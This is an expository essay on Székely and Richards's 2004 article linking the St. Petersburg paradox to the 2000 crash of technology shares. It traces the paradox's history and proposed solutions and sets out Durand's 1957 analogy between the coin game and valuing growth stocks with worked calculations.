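# Székely and Richards on the St. Petersburg Paradox and the Crash of High-Tech Stocks in 2000

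## The coin game, the pricing of shares and the article's argument in brief

The St. Petersburg paradox is a problem in probability theory that is about three centuries old. The standard rule for pricing a gamble puts an infinite price on a certain coin game, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a small sum to play it. The statisticians Székely and Richards (2004) connect this puzzle to the stock market in *The St. Petersburg paradox and the crash of high-tech stocks in 2000*, a seven-page article published in August 2004 in the "History Corner" of *The American Statistician*. They review the history of the paradox and retell the finance scholar David Durand's 1957 argument that pricing a fast-growing company's shares can run into the same problem. They conclude that investors who took the paradox seriously could have avoided the boom in technology shares of the late 1990s and the crash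 that followed.

Gábor Székely, a Hungarian probabilist who taught at Bowling Green State University in Ohio, published a book on paradoxes in probability and statistics in 1986. Donald Richards, born in Jamaica, worked at Pennsylvania State University on multivariate statistics, the study of several measured quantities at once. Their review article collects other people's resolutions of the paradox and offers no new one.

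### The game and its infinite expectation

Peter tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. He pays Paul 2 ducats if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and in general 2^k ducats if on toss k. Paul pays Peter an entrance fee before the tossing starts, and the problem is to decide how large that fee should be.

The classical answer is that a fee is fair if it equals the expected value of the game: the sum of all possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A single toss that pays 10 ducats on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 5 ducats, and 5 ducats is a fair price for it. For the St. Petersburg game the same sum looks like this:

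| First head on toss | Probability | Paul receives (ducats) | Adds to the expected value (ducats) | Chance that the game is over by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 | 15/16 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 1 | 31/32 |
| k | 1/2^k | 2^k | 1 | 1 − 1/2^k |

The probability halves and the payoff doubles from each row to the next, so their product is always 1. Each possible final toss therefore adds one ducat to the expected value, and because the number of tosses has no limit, the expected value is the infinite sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

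Suppose Peter stops after ten tosses and pays nothing if no head has come up. The expected value is then 10 ducats. If he stops after a thousand tosses, it is 1,000 ducats. For any fee, a long enough version of the game has a higher expected value, and the full game is worth at least as much as any shortened version. The full game's expected value is infinite only in the sense that it exceeds every finite amount, and the sum Paul wins is always finite.

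As the last column shows, the chance that a head comes up within the first five tosses, giving Paul 32 ducats or less, is 31/32, or about 97 percent. Half the time he gets only 2 ducats. If he paid 1,000 ducats to play, which would be a bargain by the rule, he would need nine tails in a row to make a profit, and he would lose money in 511 games out of 512.

The high expected value comes almost entirely from outcomes that Paul will almost never see. If the game stops after thirty tosses, its expected value is 30 ducats. Half of that comes from tosses 16 to 30, but Paul reaches the sixteenth toss only about once in 32,768 games. The thirtieth toss adds one ducat to the expected value because it pays more than a billion ducats with a probability of less than one in a billion.

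Strictly speaking, this is not a paradox, because nobody has derived a contradiction from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* says that the game looks like a counterexample to the rule. If the rule implies that Paul should sell everything he owns for one turn, that counts against it as an account of rationality. The entry also gives a sharper version, in which three plausible statements cannot all be true: it is rational to pay more than any finite amount for the game; Paul knows that he will receive a finite amount; and it is not rational to knowingly pay more than one will receive. Most writers have disputed the first statement and looked for a reason why the game has a finite value.

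### From a die in Basel to a journal in St. Petersburg

The game began with a die, in one of five problems that Nicolaus Bernoulli, a mathematician in Basel, sent on 9 September 1713 to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, a Frenchman who had written a book on games of chance. The exchange that followed is available in English in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In the fourth problem, A throws a die until a six appears, and B receives 1 coin if the six comes on the first throw, 2 coins if it comes on the second, 3 if it comes on the third, and so on. The fifth problem replaces these prizes with faster-growing ones, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16.

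Montmort answered that the last two problems had "no difficulty", since one only had to add up a series. Nicolaus then showed him what happens if one tries. Call the value of the doubling game x. One time in six, B throws a six at once and gets 1 coin. The other five times, B faces the same game again with every prize doubled, which must be worth 2x. So x = (1 + 10x)/6, and the only solution is x = −1/4. But a game in which B can only win cannot be worth less than nothing. (The same reasoning applied to the fourth problem gives a perfectly sensible 6 coins.)

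Nicolaus took the negative number as a sign that the value was "more than infinity". The modern explanation is that each throw adds 10/6 times as much to the sum as the one before, so the sum has no finite value, and algebra that treats x as an ordinary number gives a meaningless result. The growth-stock formula gives the same kind of negative number when it is misapplied to an assumed growth rate higher than the discount rate.

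Montmort could not believe that the value was infinite, but he was unwilling to give up the rule that produced this result. In March 1715 he wrote that his notes would fill at least sixteen pages and that he had no strength to write them up. In December 1716 he asked for more time, saying he was absent-minded and lazy. He died in 1719, and the collected letters contain no solution from him.

Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva who had read the problem in Montmort's book, introduced the coin. Writing to Nicolaus from London on 21 May 1728, he replaced the die with a coin "to render the case more simple", with prizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 coins, and remarked that no sensible person would give even 20 coins to play. Nicolaus passed this version on to his cousin Daniel Bernoulli, then at the Academy of Sciences in St. Petersburg. In 1730, dissatisfied with Daniel's first reactions, Nicolaus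 asked what a man who had committed himself to paying out the prizes would owe the other player if he wanted to be released without playing. The question resembled a legal one, and Nicolaus saw the fair price of a game as what one player justly owes another.

Daniel Bernoulli sent his cousin a draft of *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (in English, 1954) in July 1731. The St. Petersburg Academy printed the finished paper in its journal in 1738, which is how a problem from Basel came to be named after St. Petersburg. Peter, Paul and the ducats come from this paper. Daniel reports his cousin as saying that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell Paul's place in the game for twenty ducats. Daniel's Peter pays 1 ducat for a head on the first toss, while Székely and Richards have him pay 2. Each toss therefore adds half a ducat to the expected value in Daniel's version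 and one ducat in theirs, so his twenty ducats correspond to forty in their game. The expected value is infinite in both versions. Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli both answered the puzzle with what economists now call utility, the idea that a sum of money may be worth less to a person than its size suggests.

### What a share is worth

A share, like Paul's place in the game, is a claim on a series of payments with no fixed end, though none of these men was thinking about the stock market in the modern sense. A share is a small part of a company, which may from time to time pay its owners some of its profits as a dividend. One standard way to price a share is to estimate what all its future dividends are worth today.

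A ducat next year is worth less than a ducat now, because the owner of a ducat now can lend it out in the meantime. At 7 percent interest, 0.935 ducats lent today become 1 ducat in a year. The present value of a ducat due in one year is therefore 1/1.07, or about 0.935 ducats. A ducat due in two years is worth 1/1.07², or 0.873, a ducat due in ten years 0.508, and a ducat due in fifty years 0.034. This marking down is called discounting, and the 7 percent is the discount rate, usually written i. (The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, uses the same words for the rate at which it lends to banks. That is a different thing.)

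Take a share that pays 1 ducat at the end of every year forever, with no growth. Its present value V is the endless sum

V = 1/1.07 + 1/1.07² + 1/1.07³ + ...

Multiplying both sides by 1.07 turns the right-hand side into 1 plus the original sum, so 1.07V = 1 + V and V = 1/0.07, or about 14.3 ducats. Nicolaus Bernoulli used much the same trick to get −1/4, but it is legitimate here because the terms shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite. We can also check the answer without algebra, since 14.3 ducats lent at 7 percent earn 1 ducat a year in interest indefinitely, the same income the share provides.

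So a share can pay infinitely many dividends and still have a modest price. The first ten dividends account for about 7.0 of the 14.3 ducats and the first fifty for 13.8. All the dividends after the fiftieth year add less than half a ducat. The price depends on the discount rate, and would be 20 ducats at 5 percent and 10 ducats at 10 percent.

Each term is smaller than the one before, which keeps the price down. In the coin game, the terms do not shrink, because the payoffs grow exactly as fast as the probabilities fall. The same happens with a share if its dividends grow each year at the rate at which the investor discounts them. Every future year then adds an equal amount to the present value, so the sum is infinite.

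### Technology shares and the argument of the article

This matters most for growth stocks, which are shares in companies whose revenues grow much faster than the economy. Around the turn of the century, these were mainly technology companies. The usual measure of their performance is the Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares that trade on the Nasdaq exchange. According to Pastor and Veronesi's *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004), the index stood at 1,114 in August 1996, closed at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 and was back at 1,114 in October 2002. It had risen to four and a half times its starting level and then fallen 78 percent. It did not close above its old record until 23 April 2015, according to Fortune's *Nasdaq surpasses Internet-bubble peak to set new record* (2015).

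In the same report Walter Price, a technology fund manager, recalled that many high-growth companies in 2000 sold for 200 or 300 times the next year's earnings. The share in the example above sells for 14.3 times its yearly payment. An investor who discounted at 7 percent and paid 200 times earnings would therefore be paying more than nine-tenths of the price for future growth, even if the company paid out all its earnings.

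Székely and Richards first go through the history of the paradox and some related games, including attempts to explain why Paul should pay only a modest fee to play the coin game. Then they turn to Durand, who changed the game's odds and payoffs so that its expected payoff equalled the present value of a share with steadily growing dividends. On this analogy, an investor who assumes that a company will keep up a very high growth rate forever is like a Paul who accepts the infinite expected value and pays accordingly. They then move to recent history and conclude that "an analysis and application of the St. Petersburg paradox" could have prevented both the run-up in share prices and the losses that followed. Unlike Durand's analogy, which can be checked mathematically, this conclusion depends on how investors in the late 1990s arrived at the prices they paid. Székely returned to the subject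 in 2005 with a published response whose title began "Remain Steadfast With the St. Petersburg Paradox".

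## Proposed solutions to the paradox, 1713 to 2004

Each solution that Székely and Richards review changes the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... so that it stops or its terms shrink. Some leave out the rarest outcomes, some limit the payoffs, some count large amounts of money at less than face value, and some replace the single game with a long series of games. Most of the resulting prices lie between 4 and 25 ducats, roughly what people would pay, but the changes are hard to justify.

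### Leaving out the rarest outcomes

Nicolaus Bernoulli thought that a sensible person treats a very improbable outcome as impossible. His uncle Jacob Bernoulli had a similar idea. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, quotes Jacob, who wanted magistrates to decide whether a judge needed 99/100 or 999/1000 of certainty to treat something as certain.

If Paul ignores every outcome with a probability below 1/1,000, only the first nine tosses count and the game is worth 9 ducats. A threshold of 1/10,000 gives 13 ducats, and 1/1,000,000 gives 19. The French naturalist Buffon argued for 1/10,000 in a 1777 essay because a healthy man of fifty-six does not worry about dying within the next twenty-four hours, although mortality tables put that risk at about 1/10,000. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated the essay into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s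 ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*.

But a common habit is not necessarily rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that a shuffled deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders. Each order is far less probable than any threshold Buffon had in mind, so by his rule Paul should ignore them all, even though one of them must come up.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith proposed a more careful version in 2014, in which the threshold may vary between decisions. He argued that no norm of rationality can demand infinite precision, and that Paul may therefore ignore sufficiently small probabilities. This allows Paul to refuse a high fee, but it also allows him to count every toss and pay a fortune. Yoaav Isaacs replied in 2016 that Smith's principles, taken together, sometimes commit a person to arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

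### A limit on what Peter can pay

Suppose instead that Peter has one million ducats and pays out all of them whenever he owes more. He can pay the 524,288 ducats due if the game ends on the nineteenth toss, but not the 1,048,576 due on the twentieth. The first nineteen tosses add 19 ducats to the expected value. The chance that the game lasts longer is 1/524,288, which multiplied by a million ducats adds 1.91, so the game is worth 20.91 ducats. If Peter has a billion ducats, the game is worth only 30.86. Buffon similarly reasoned that the payoff on the thirtieth toss would take about all the money in France.

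The economist Paul Samuelson argued that Peter would never offer the game at a price Paul would accept, because Peter's expected loss is infinite, just as Paul's expected gain is. In *The Petersburg Paradox*, the game theorist Shapley (1972) concluded that no rational person would believe in the promised payoff, and that the puzzle therefore does not refute valuing gambles by their expected monetary value.

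Peter's limited wealth is a good reason for Paul to pay little to play against any real Peter, but Paul has to be completely sure that the limit exists. If he allows even a one-in-a-billion chance that Peter can pay whatever he owes, the expected value is infinite again, because a billionth of an infinite amount is still infinite. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson made this point in 2012. The payoffs also need not be money. Robert Aumann suggested religious or aesthetic experiences, which do not depend on Peter's bank balance.

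### Money that is worth less the more one has

Gabriel Cramer's letter of 1728 contains two proposals. One is that beyond 10 or 20 million coins, more money brings no more pleasure. If Paul values every payoff above 2^24 ducats (about 16.8 million) as if it were 2^24, the game is worth 24 + 1 = 25 ducats to him. The other is that the utility of a sum grows as its square root, so that four times the money is worth only twice as much. The expected utility of the game is then

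√2/2 + √4/4 + √8/8 + ... = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414.

The sum of money with this utility is 2.414², or about 5.83 ducats. (With his own payoffs of 1, 2, 4 and so on, Cramer got half of that, about 2.9.)

Daniel Bernoulli assumed that the utility of a small gain is proportional to the gain and inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. One ducat then means as much to a man with 100 ducats as ten ducats do to a man with 1,000, and utility grows as the logarithm of wealth. If Paul owns nothing except his place in the game, his expected utility is

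(1/2) ln 2 + (1/4) ln 4 + (1/8) ln 8 + ... = (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + ...) ln 2 = 2 ln 2 = ln 4,

and he should sell the place for exactly 4 ducats. A richer Paul can better afford the risk. According to Libor (2011), in *Financial and Economic Aspects of St. Petersburg Paradox*, the price is about 11 ducats for someone with 1,000. It is about 21 for someone with a million, so each doubling of Paul's wealth adds roughly one ducat.

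Karl Menger, an Austrian mathematician, showed in 1934 that the paradox returns if the payoffs are larger. If Peter pays 2^(2^k) ducats when the first head comes on toss k, the payoffs are 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion, and so on. The logarithm of the payoff on toss k is 2^k ln 2. Multiplying this by the probability 1/2^k gives ln 2 for every toss, so the expected utility is infinite. With Cramer's square-root utility, payoffs of 4^k are enough to make the expected utility infinite. The same method works for any utility function that rises without limit, because each toss k can be given a payoff with a utility of at least 2^k.

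The physicist Peters (2011) argued that Menger had made a mathematical mistake. Menger added up the utility of the payoffs but left out the utility Paul gives up when he pays the fee. As the fee approaches his whole fortune, that loss also grows without limit. Peters also noticed that the lowest payoff in Menger's original game is more than six times the player's wealth, so a player who stakes everything cannot lose.

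These corrections show that even logarithmic utility limits the fee, but with payoffs of 4, 16, 256 and so on, the limit is absurdly high. If Paul owns 1,000 ducats and borrows 3 to pay a fee of 1,003, then after repaying the loan he has 1 ducat half the time, 13 a quarter of the time, and 253 an eighth of the time. He loses most of his fortune in seven games out of eight, yet his expected utility from playing is infinite. Menger's objection still holds in this form, and Peters himself warns against following the rule literally in such games.

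Menger's construction fails if utility is bounded, meaning that no amount of anything is worth more than some fixed maximum. Kenneth Arrow defended this assumption, and a standard axiom of utility theory supports it. If Paul prefers C to B and B to A, the axiom requires some lottery between A and C that he finds exactly as good as B. Suppose A is 1 ducat, B is 2 ducats, and C is a game with infinite utility. Any chance of C makes the lottery better than 2 ducats, but without that chance Paul gets only 1 ducat. No lottery is exactly as good as B, so Paul must give up either the axiom or the infinite utility.

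He could reasonably give up the axiom, since one would expect it to fail in a game of this kind. A bound also has strange consequences. Someone whose life already has 99.9 percent of the maximum utility would refuse a 0.2 percent risk of losing it all, however large the prize. It is also unclear why the value of, say, further happy days in Heaven should level off. Bounded utility removes the infinite price, but it requires a claim about value that has little to do with coin tossing.

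### Staking a share of one's funds

The English mathematician William Allen Whitworth took a different approach in 1870. He assumed that a prudent gambler risks a fixed share of his funds each time rather than a fixed amount. After a loss he bets less, so he never goes broke, and his funds grow or shrink by multiplication. Suppose that each game costs c ducats, that Paul can buy any fraction of a game, and that he always stakes a share f of his funds. A payoff of X then multiplies his funds by

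1 − f + fX/c.

In a long series, the average logarithm of this factor determines whether Paul gets richer. If he stakes everything each time at a fee of 4 ducats, his long-run growth rate is zero. Györfi and Kevei (2010), in *On the rate of convergence of the St. Petersburg game*, give 38.5 percent as the best share of his funds to stake at this price. His funds then grow by about 11 percent per game in the long run.

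The fee of 4 ducats matches Daniel Bernoulli's price because the calculation is the same. Bernoulli had to make an assumption about how people value money, whereas here the logarithm comes from repeated multiplication. Peters uses this difference to argue more generally that Paul should consider how his own wealth grows over time rather than an average over many imaginary Pauls.

However, Whitworth's rule sets the size of the stake without limiting the fee. Because the expected payoff is infinite, Paul's funds will grow at any finite fee if he stakes a small enough share of them. The argument also assumes a long series of games, but the original question was about a single game.

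### Buffon's trials and Feller's fee

Buffon had a child play the game 2,048 times. The payoffs were 1, 2, 4 écus and so on, and the table shows them doubled to match the ducat payoffs used here.

| First head on toss | Games expected | Games observed | Payoff (ducats) | Total paid (ducats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,061 | 2 | 2,122 |
| 2 | 512 | 494 | 4 | 1,976 |
| 3 | 256 | 232 | 8 | 1,856 |
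| 4 | 128 | 137 | 16 | 2,192 |
| 5 | 64 | 56 | 32 | 1,792 |
| 6 | 32 | 29 | 64 | 1,856 |
| 7 | 16 | 25 | 128 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 256 | 2,048 |
| 9 | 4 | 6 | 512 | 3,072 |
| 10 or later | 4 | 0 | 1,024 or more | 0 |
| All | 2,048 | 2,048 | | 20,114 |

(Buffon's text has 1,060 games in the first row, but his total requires 1,061.) The average is 9.82 ducats a game. The expected total in each of the first nine rows is 2,048 ducats, or one ducat per game, and the observed totals are close to this.

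Samuelson complained about this experiment in a passage that Székely and Richards quote, but he seems to have read 2,048 games as 2,048 tosses. The games in the table took 4,040 tosses, close to the expected two per game. With 2,048 tosses, the child would have finished only about 1,024 games.

A better reason for caution is that the average depends heavily on luck. The chance that none of 2,048 games goes past the ninth toss is about 2 percent, so the child's longest games were unusually short. A single game ending on toss 16 would have added 65,536 ducats and raised the average from about 10 to about 42. Buffon knew that the average also depends on the number of games. He estimated 11 ducats (5½ of his écus) a game for 2,048 games and about 20 for a million games, but dismissed the larger figure because playing that many would take more than thirteen years.

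William Feller, a probability theorist, turned this pattern into a theorem in 1945. In n games, about n/2 should end on the first toss, n/4 on the second, and so on down to a single game on toss log₂ n. Each of these tosses contributes about n ducats, for a total of n log₂ n. Feller proved that as n grows, the ratio of Paul's total winnings to n log₂ n is increasingly likely to be close to 1. If Paul pays n log₂ n ducats for the whole series, his gain or loss will therefore probably be small compared with the fees. For 2,048 games the fee is 11 ducats per game, so Buffon's Paul would have paid 22,528 ducats and lost 2,414.

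Feller called such a fee "fair", but not in the classical sense of a fee equal to the expected value. In an abstract printed in Schweitzer and Feller (1946), he described a different game to show how much the two senses can differ. The expected loss in that game is zero, but the player becomes almost certain to be behind as the number of games grows.

Peter has reason to object to Feller's fee. Csörgő and Simons, in *Pooling strategies for St Petersburg gamblers*, calculated that Paul finishes a long series ahead about 79 percent of the time. Peter can never win more than log₂ n − 2 ducats a game, because Paul always gets at least 2, but Peter's possible losses have no limit. For each to have an even chance of finishing ahead, Paul would have to pay about 2.6 ducats more per game. Györfi and Kevei add that if Paul plays forever, single enormous payoffs will repeatedly push his winnings above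 any given multiple of Feller's fee.

Feller's formula gives a fee of log₂ 1 = 0 for one game and 1 ducat per game for two games, both less than the smallest payoff. The formula is for long series of games and does not determine the price of a single game.

Hugo Steinhaus, a Polish mathematician, found a way to set the fees without fixing the number of games in advance. Write a 2 in every other place of an endless row, a 4 in every other place still empty, then an 8 in every other remaining place, and so on:

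2, 4, 2, 8, 2, 4, 2, 16, 2, 4, 2, 8, ...

Paul pays these amounts for successive games. In the long run, half the fees are 2 ducats, a quarter are 4 and an eighth are 8, the same proportions as Peter's payoffs. The first eight fees average 5 ducats, and the average keeps growing with the number of games, as Feller's fee does.

### Games in which the order of adding matters

In the original game all the payoffs are positive, and the terms of the expected value add up to infinity in any order. Székely and Richards also discuss Guttman's game, which pays Paul (−2)^k ducats if the first head comes on toss k. Peter pays Paul 2^k ducats if k is even, and Paul pays Peter that amount if k is odd. The expected value would be the sum −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − ..., whose running total alternates between −1 and 0.

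Now divide the possible final tosses into groups of three, with r = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

| Grouping | First three groups | Contribution of every group |
|---|---|---|
| {2r − 1, 4r − 2, 4r} | {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} | −1 + 1 + 1 = +1 |
| {2r, 4r − 3, 4r − 1} | {2, 1, 3}, {4, 5, 7}, {6, 9, 11} | +1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |

(The article misprints the last of these sets, which should be {6, 9, 11}.) Both groupings include every toss exactly once. Suppose someone watches the game and tells Paul only which group the final toss belongs to. If the groups come from the upper row, Paul expects a profit whatever he hears, such as an average of 16/13 of a ducat for {1, 2, 4}. If they come from the lower row, he expects a loss whatever he hears, such as an average of 8/7 of a ducat for {1, 2, 3}. So Paul can argue from the upper row that he should play, and equally well from the lower row that he should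 refuse.

The game has no expected value, and the mistake is to assume that it does. Paul's possible gains alone add up to infinity, as do his possible losses, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. The calculation therefore does not support a price of zero, though that price may look natural because the gains and losses alternate.

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published a subtler example in the same year as the article. In their Pasadena game, if the first head comes on toss k, Paul receives 2^k/k when k is odd and pays 2^k/k when k is even. The terms of the game's expected value, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ..., add up to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, when taken in the order of the tosses. Rearranging them can halve the sum or produce any other total. Nover and Hájek imagine the payoffs written on cards that someone drops and picks up in a different order, which should not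 change what the game is worth.

Kenny Easwaran argued in 2008 for the price of 0.69. Over a large enough fixed number of games, Paul's average result is almost certain to be very close to it. Feller had proved this kind of convergence, but here the price per game stays constant as the number of games grows. Paul Bartha later constructed a similar game for which no such price exists.

### Comparing infinite games

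Later writers have often asked which of two games is better, rather than what price to pay for one. If Peter adds one ducat to every payoff of the St. Petersburg game, the new game is plainly better, but both have an infinite expected value. In 2008 Mark Colyvan proposed taking the difference between the two games' payoffs for each outcome, multiplying it by the outcome's probability, and adding up the results. This makes the new game better by exactly one ducat. The method fails when the differences are infinite. For example, two games might each offer a free turn at the St. Petersburg game as a bonus, one if the first head comes on the second toss and the other if it comes on the third. The first game is better because its bonus is twice as likely, but the calculation again ends in infinity minus infinity.

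Csörgő and Simons compared infinite expectations in another way and found that two Pauls can gain by cooperating. Each plays one game after agreeing to split the total winnings equally. Each is then at least as likely to receive more than any given amount as he would be playing alone, and the advantage is worth one ducat to him. Peter pays out the same total either way. This could not happen if the expected value were finite, because splitting would then leave each player's expectation unchanged.

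If the payoffs were losses, the same arithmetic would make sharing them worse for both players, contrary to the usual reason for buying insurance. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, list studies in which distributions with an infinite mean fit real losses from nuclear accidents, cyber attacks and some earthquakes. Actual losses are always finite, so one can make the mean finite by assuming a maximum loss, but Chen and Wang warn that the results may then depend on the chosen maximum or even be misleading. In Peter's game, making the bank a thousand times richer raises the price by only about 10 ducats. For losses with a heavier tail, where very large amounts are less rare, the choice of maximum can matter far more, and the average of past losses may keep rising as more data come in.

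## Durand's growth-stock game of 1957 and later changes to it

An investor who expects a company's dividends to grow forever may find that its shares are worth an infinite amount. Clendenin and Van Cleave (1954) pointed this out in *Growth and Common Stock Values*, three years before Durand. They wrote that they had "not yet seen any growth stocks marketed at the price of infinity dollars" but would be watching for one. They also suspected that sceptical investors would discount large, remote dividends at a higher rate, which is enough to make the price finite. If a dividend of 1 ducat grows at 7 percent forever, and Paul discounts at 7 percent for the first fifty years and at 10 percent after that, the share is worth about 80 ducats.

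Durand thought this good point would have been even better if they had noticed the resemblance to the St. Petersburg game. His own article, *Growth Stocks and the Petersburg Paradox*, appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in September 1957, and Chew (2022) reprints long extracts from it in *St Petersburg Paradox*. Investors at the time were eager for growth, and Durand asked whether the market might sometimes pay too much for it.

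### The game and the growth-stock formula

In Durand's game, Peter tosses a coin that lands heads with probability i/(1 + i), where i is the discount rate. If the discount rate is 7 percent, the probability of heads is about 6.5 percent. Peter pays Paul D ducats if the first toss is a tail, D(1 + g) if the second is also a tail, D(1 + g)² if the third is too, and so on. The first head ends the game, and Paul keeps what he has received.

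Each toss lands tails with probability 1/(1 + i). Paul gets the dividend for toss t only if the first t tosses are all tails, which has a probability of 1/(1 + i)^t. His expected payoff V is therefore

V = D/(1 + i) + D(1 + g)/(1 + i)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + i)³ + ...

Each term is (1 + g)/(1 + i) times the one before. If g is smaller than i, the terms shrink, and the sum satisfies (1 + i)V = D + (1 + g)V, so that

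V = D/(i − g).

If g equals i, every term is D/(1 + i). If g is larger, the terms grow. The sum is infinite in both cases.

This is also the present value of a share whose first dividend is D and whose dividends grow at the rate g. The discount factor 1/(1 + i)^t equals the probability of t tails in a row in the game. At 7 percent, for example, a ducat due in ten years is worth 0.508 ducats today, and the chance of ten tails in a row is also 0.508. Discounting at 7 percent therefore has the same effect on the value as a constant 6.5 percent chance each year that the payments stop for good.

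In *Some Problems of Growth and Appreciation*, a chapter of a study of bank shares, Durand (1957) traced the formula, which predates the game, to a 1938 book by the economist John Burr Williams. He also thanked several people for bringing the formula to his attention, including Myron Gordon, after whom many people now name it.

With a discount rate of 7 percent and a first dividend of 1 ducat, the game has these values:

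| Growth rate of dividends | Expected payoff (ducats) | Median payoff (ducats) | Chance of receiving at least the expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3 | 10.0 | 36% |
| 5% | 50 | 12.6 | 17% |
| 6% | 100 | 13.2 | 10% |
| 6.5% | 200 | 13.5 | 6% |
| 7% | infinite | 13.8 | 0% |

The expected payoff doubles when growth rises from 6 to 6.5 percent and becomes infinite at 7 percent. The median payoff, which is the middle one when the results of a great many games are ranked, hardly changes, because half of all games end within about ten tosses, too soon for the growth rate to matter much.

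The investment writer Benjamin Graham gave the same figures in the 1962 edition of his textbook *Security Analysis*, in a passage that Chew quotes. He thought the method gave fairly plausible results for growth rates up to about 5 percent. At 6.5 percent it valued a share at 200 times its dividend, and at 7 percent no price was too high.

Most of that 200 ducats comes from dividends more than a century away. Such dividends account for 63 percent of the price when the growth rate is 6.5 percent, 15 percent when it is 5 percent, and about 0.1 percent when there is no growth.

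### How the large payoffs behave

After n tails, Paul has received D((1 + g)^n − 1)/g ducats in total, and the chance of getting at least that far is 1/(1 + i)^n. Combining the two gives the chance of receiving at least x ducats, for any x that is a possible payoff:

(1 + gx/D)^(−α), where α = ln(1 + i)/ln(1 + g).

When x is large, the 1 inside the bracket matters little, and the chance is roughly proportional to x^(−α), a power law with exponent α. With i at 7 percent, the exponent is 1.39 for a growth rate of 5 percent, 1.07 for 6.5 percent and exactly 1 for 7 percent. At an exponent of 1, a payoff twice as large is half as likely, as in the St. Petersburg game, and the expected value is infinite.

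The variance of the payoff, the usual measure of how widely results spread around their average, becomes infinite well before that point. This happens when the power law's exponent is 2 or less, which in Durand's game at 7 percent means once dividends grow by more than about 3.4 percent a year. At 5 percent growth, the expected payoff is 50 ducats, but Paul would have to play a very large number of games before he could count on an average close to it.

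The St. Petersburg game is an extreme case of Durand's. If i and g are both 1, or 100 percent, the coin is fair and the dividends double. If the first dividend is 2 ducats, Paul receives a total of 0, 2, 6, 14 or 30 ducats when the first head comes on toss 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The total is always 2 ducats less than Peter pays for the same toss in the St. Petersburg game.

### Certain payments and probable ones

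The two calculations agree, but Eisdorfer and Giaccotto (2014) note in *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing* that the share formula treats every future payment as certain and discounts it for the delay, while Peter makes each payment only with some probability.

Suppose that the growth rate and discount rate are both 7 percent and Paul pays 200 ducats. In the game, he has a 6 percent chance of getting his money back. If the dividends were certain, he would be sure to get it back, but recovering it with 7 percent interest would take 214 years. The best reason for refusing to pay a high fee in the coin game is that large payoffs are rare, and this reason doesn't apply when the dividends are certain, however late they come.

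Real companies fall between the two cases because they can fail. Interest of 3 percent a year and a 3.7 percent yearly chance of failure have the same effect as a discount rate of 7 percent. Durand's game is partly a literal description of such a company. But an investor who has already included the risk of failure in the discount rate cannot count it again as a reason to pay less than the formula gives.

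### Where the growth comes from

Durand derived the growth rate from three quantities: a company's book value (roughly what its accounts show as belonging to the shareholders), its yearly earnings, and the part of the earnings it pays out. Let r be the return on book value and p the share of earnings paid out as dividends. The company keeps the rest and invests it, so its book value grows at the rate

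g = (1 − p)r.

If r and p never change, earnings and dividends grow at this rate too. A company with a book value of 100 ducats that earns 10 percent and pays out half its earnings has a first dividend of 5 ducats and grows at 5 percent. Discounted at 7 percent, it is worth 250 ducats. A lower payout raises this value. If the company pays out only 40 percent, the dividend falls to 4 ducats, but growth rises to 6 percent and the value rises to 400 ducats. At a payout of 35 percent it is worth 700 ducats, and at 30 percent its value is infinite.

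This happens because the company earns 10 percent on its capital, while its owners discount future payouts at 7 percent. If it earned exactly 7 percent, it would be worth its book value of 100 ducats at any payout. If it earned less, retaining earnings would lower its value.

The bank shares Durand studied fitted this pattern only loosely. Just three of seventeen New York banks sold above book value in early 1953, and these three had high earnings and retained much of them. He could barely make out the same tendency among twenty-five large banks elsewhere. Investors also seemed to give dividends a high weight, although the formula gave them none. He concluded that bank shares were not growth stocks and that the formula was of doubtful use even for growth stocks.

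### Why Paul should pay less

Durand sorted the reasons for refusing the formula's price the same way he had sorted the solutions to the St. Petersburg paradox. Some are that growth cannot go on as assumed, and others are that the share is worth less to Paul than its present value even if growth does continue that way.

Growth must end eventually, since astronomers, as Durand remarked, expected the world to end in about 10 billion years. Even with that limit, the stock would be worth more than 9 billion ducats if dividends grew at the discount rate, because each year of growth would add 0.93 ducats to its value. For the price to be below 100 ducats, growth would have to stop within about 107 years.

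Competition is a better reason to expect an early end. For g to reach i, the company must earn at least i/(1 − p) on its capital, or 11.7 percent if the discount rate is 7 percent and it pays out 40 percent of its earnings. It must earn this forever on a growing amount of capital. But according to economic theory, returns on new investment should fall towards the ordinary rate of interest. Durand inferred that a growth company can invest only a limited amount of capital at unusually high returns. Valuing it then depends mainly on estimating how long those returns will last. Clendenin and Van Cleave had argued that rapid growth could continue only through long-run inflation, which would normally also raise the discount rate.

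If Paul insists on perpetual growth, he can still appeal to utility. Suppose he has Cramer's square-root utility, spends each dividend when it arrives, and discounts its utility at 7 percent. A first dividend of 1 ducat growing at 7 percent forever is then as good to him as a constant 3.87 ducats a year, which would cost about 55 ducats. The price is now finite, but it becomes infinite again if dividends grow by 14.5 percent a year, a rate that many young companies exceed for a while.

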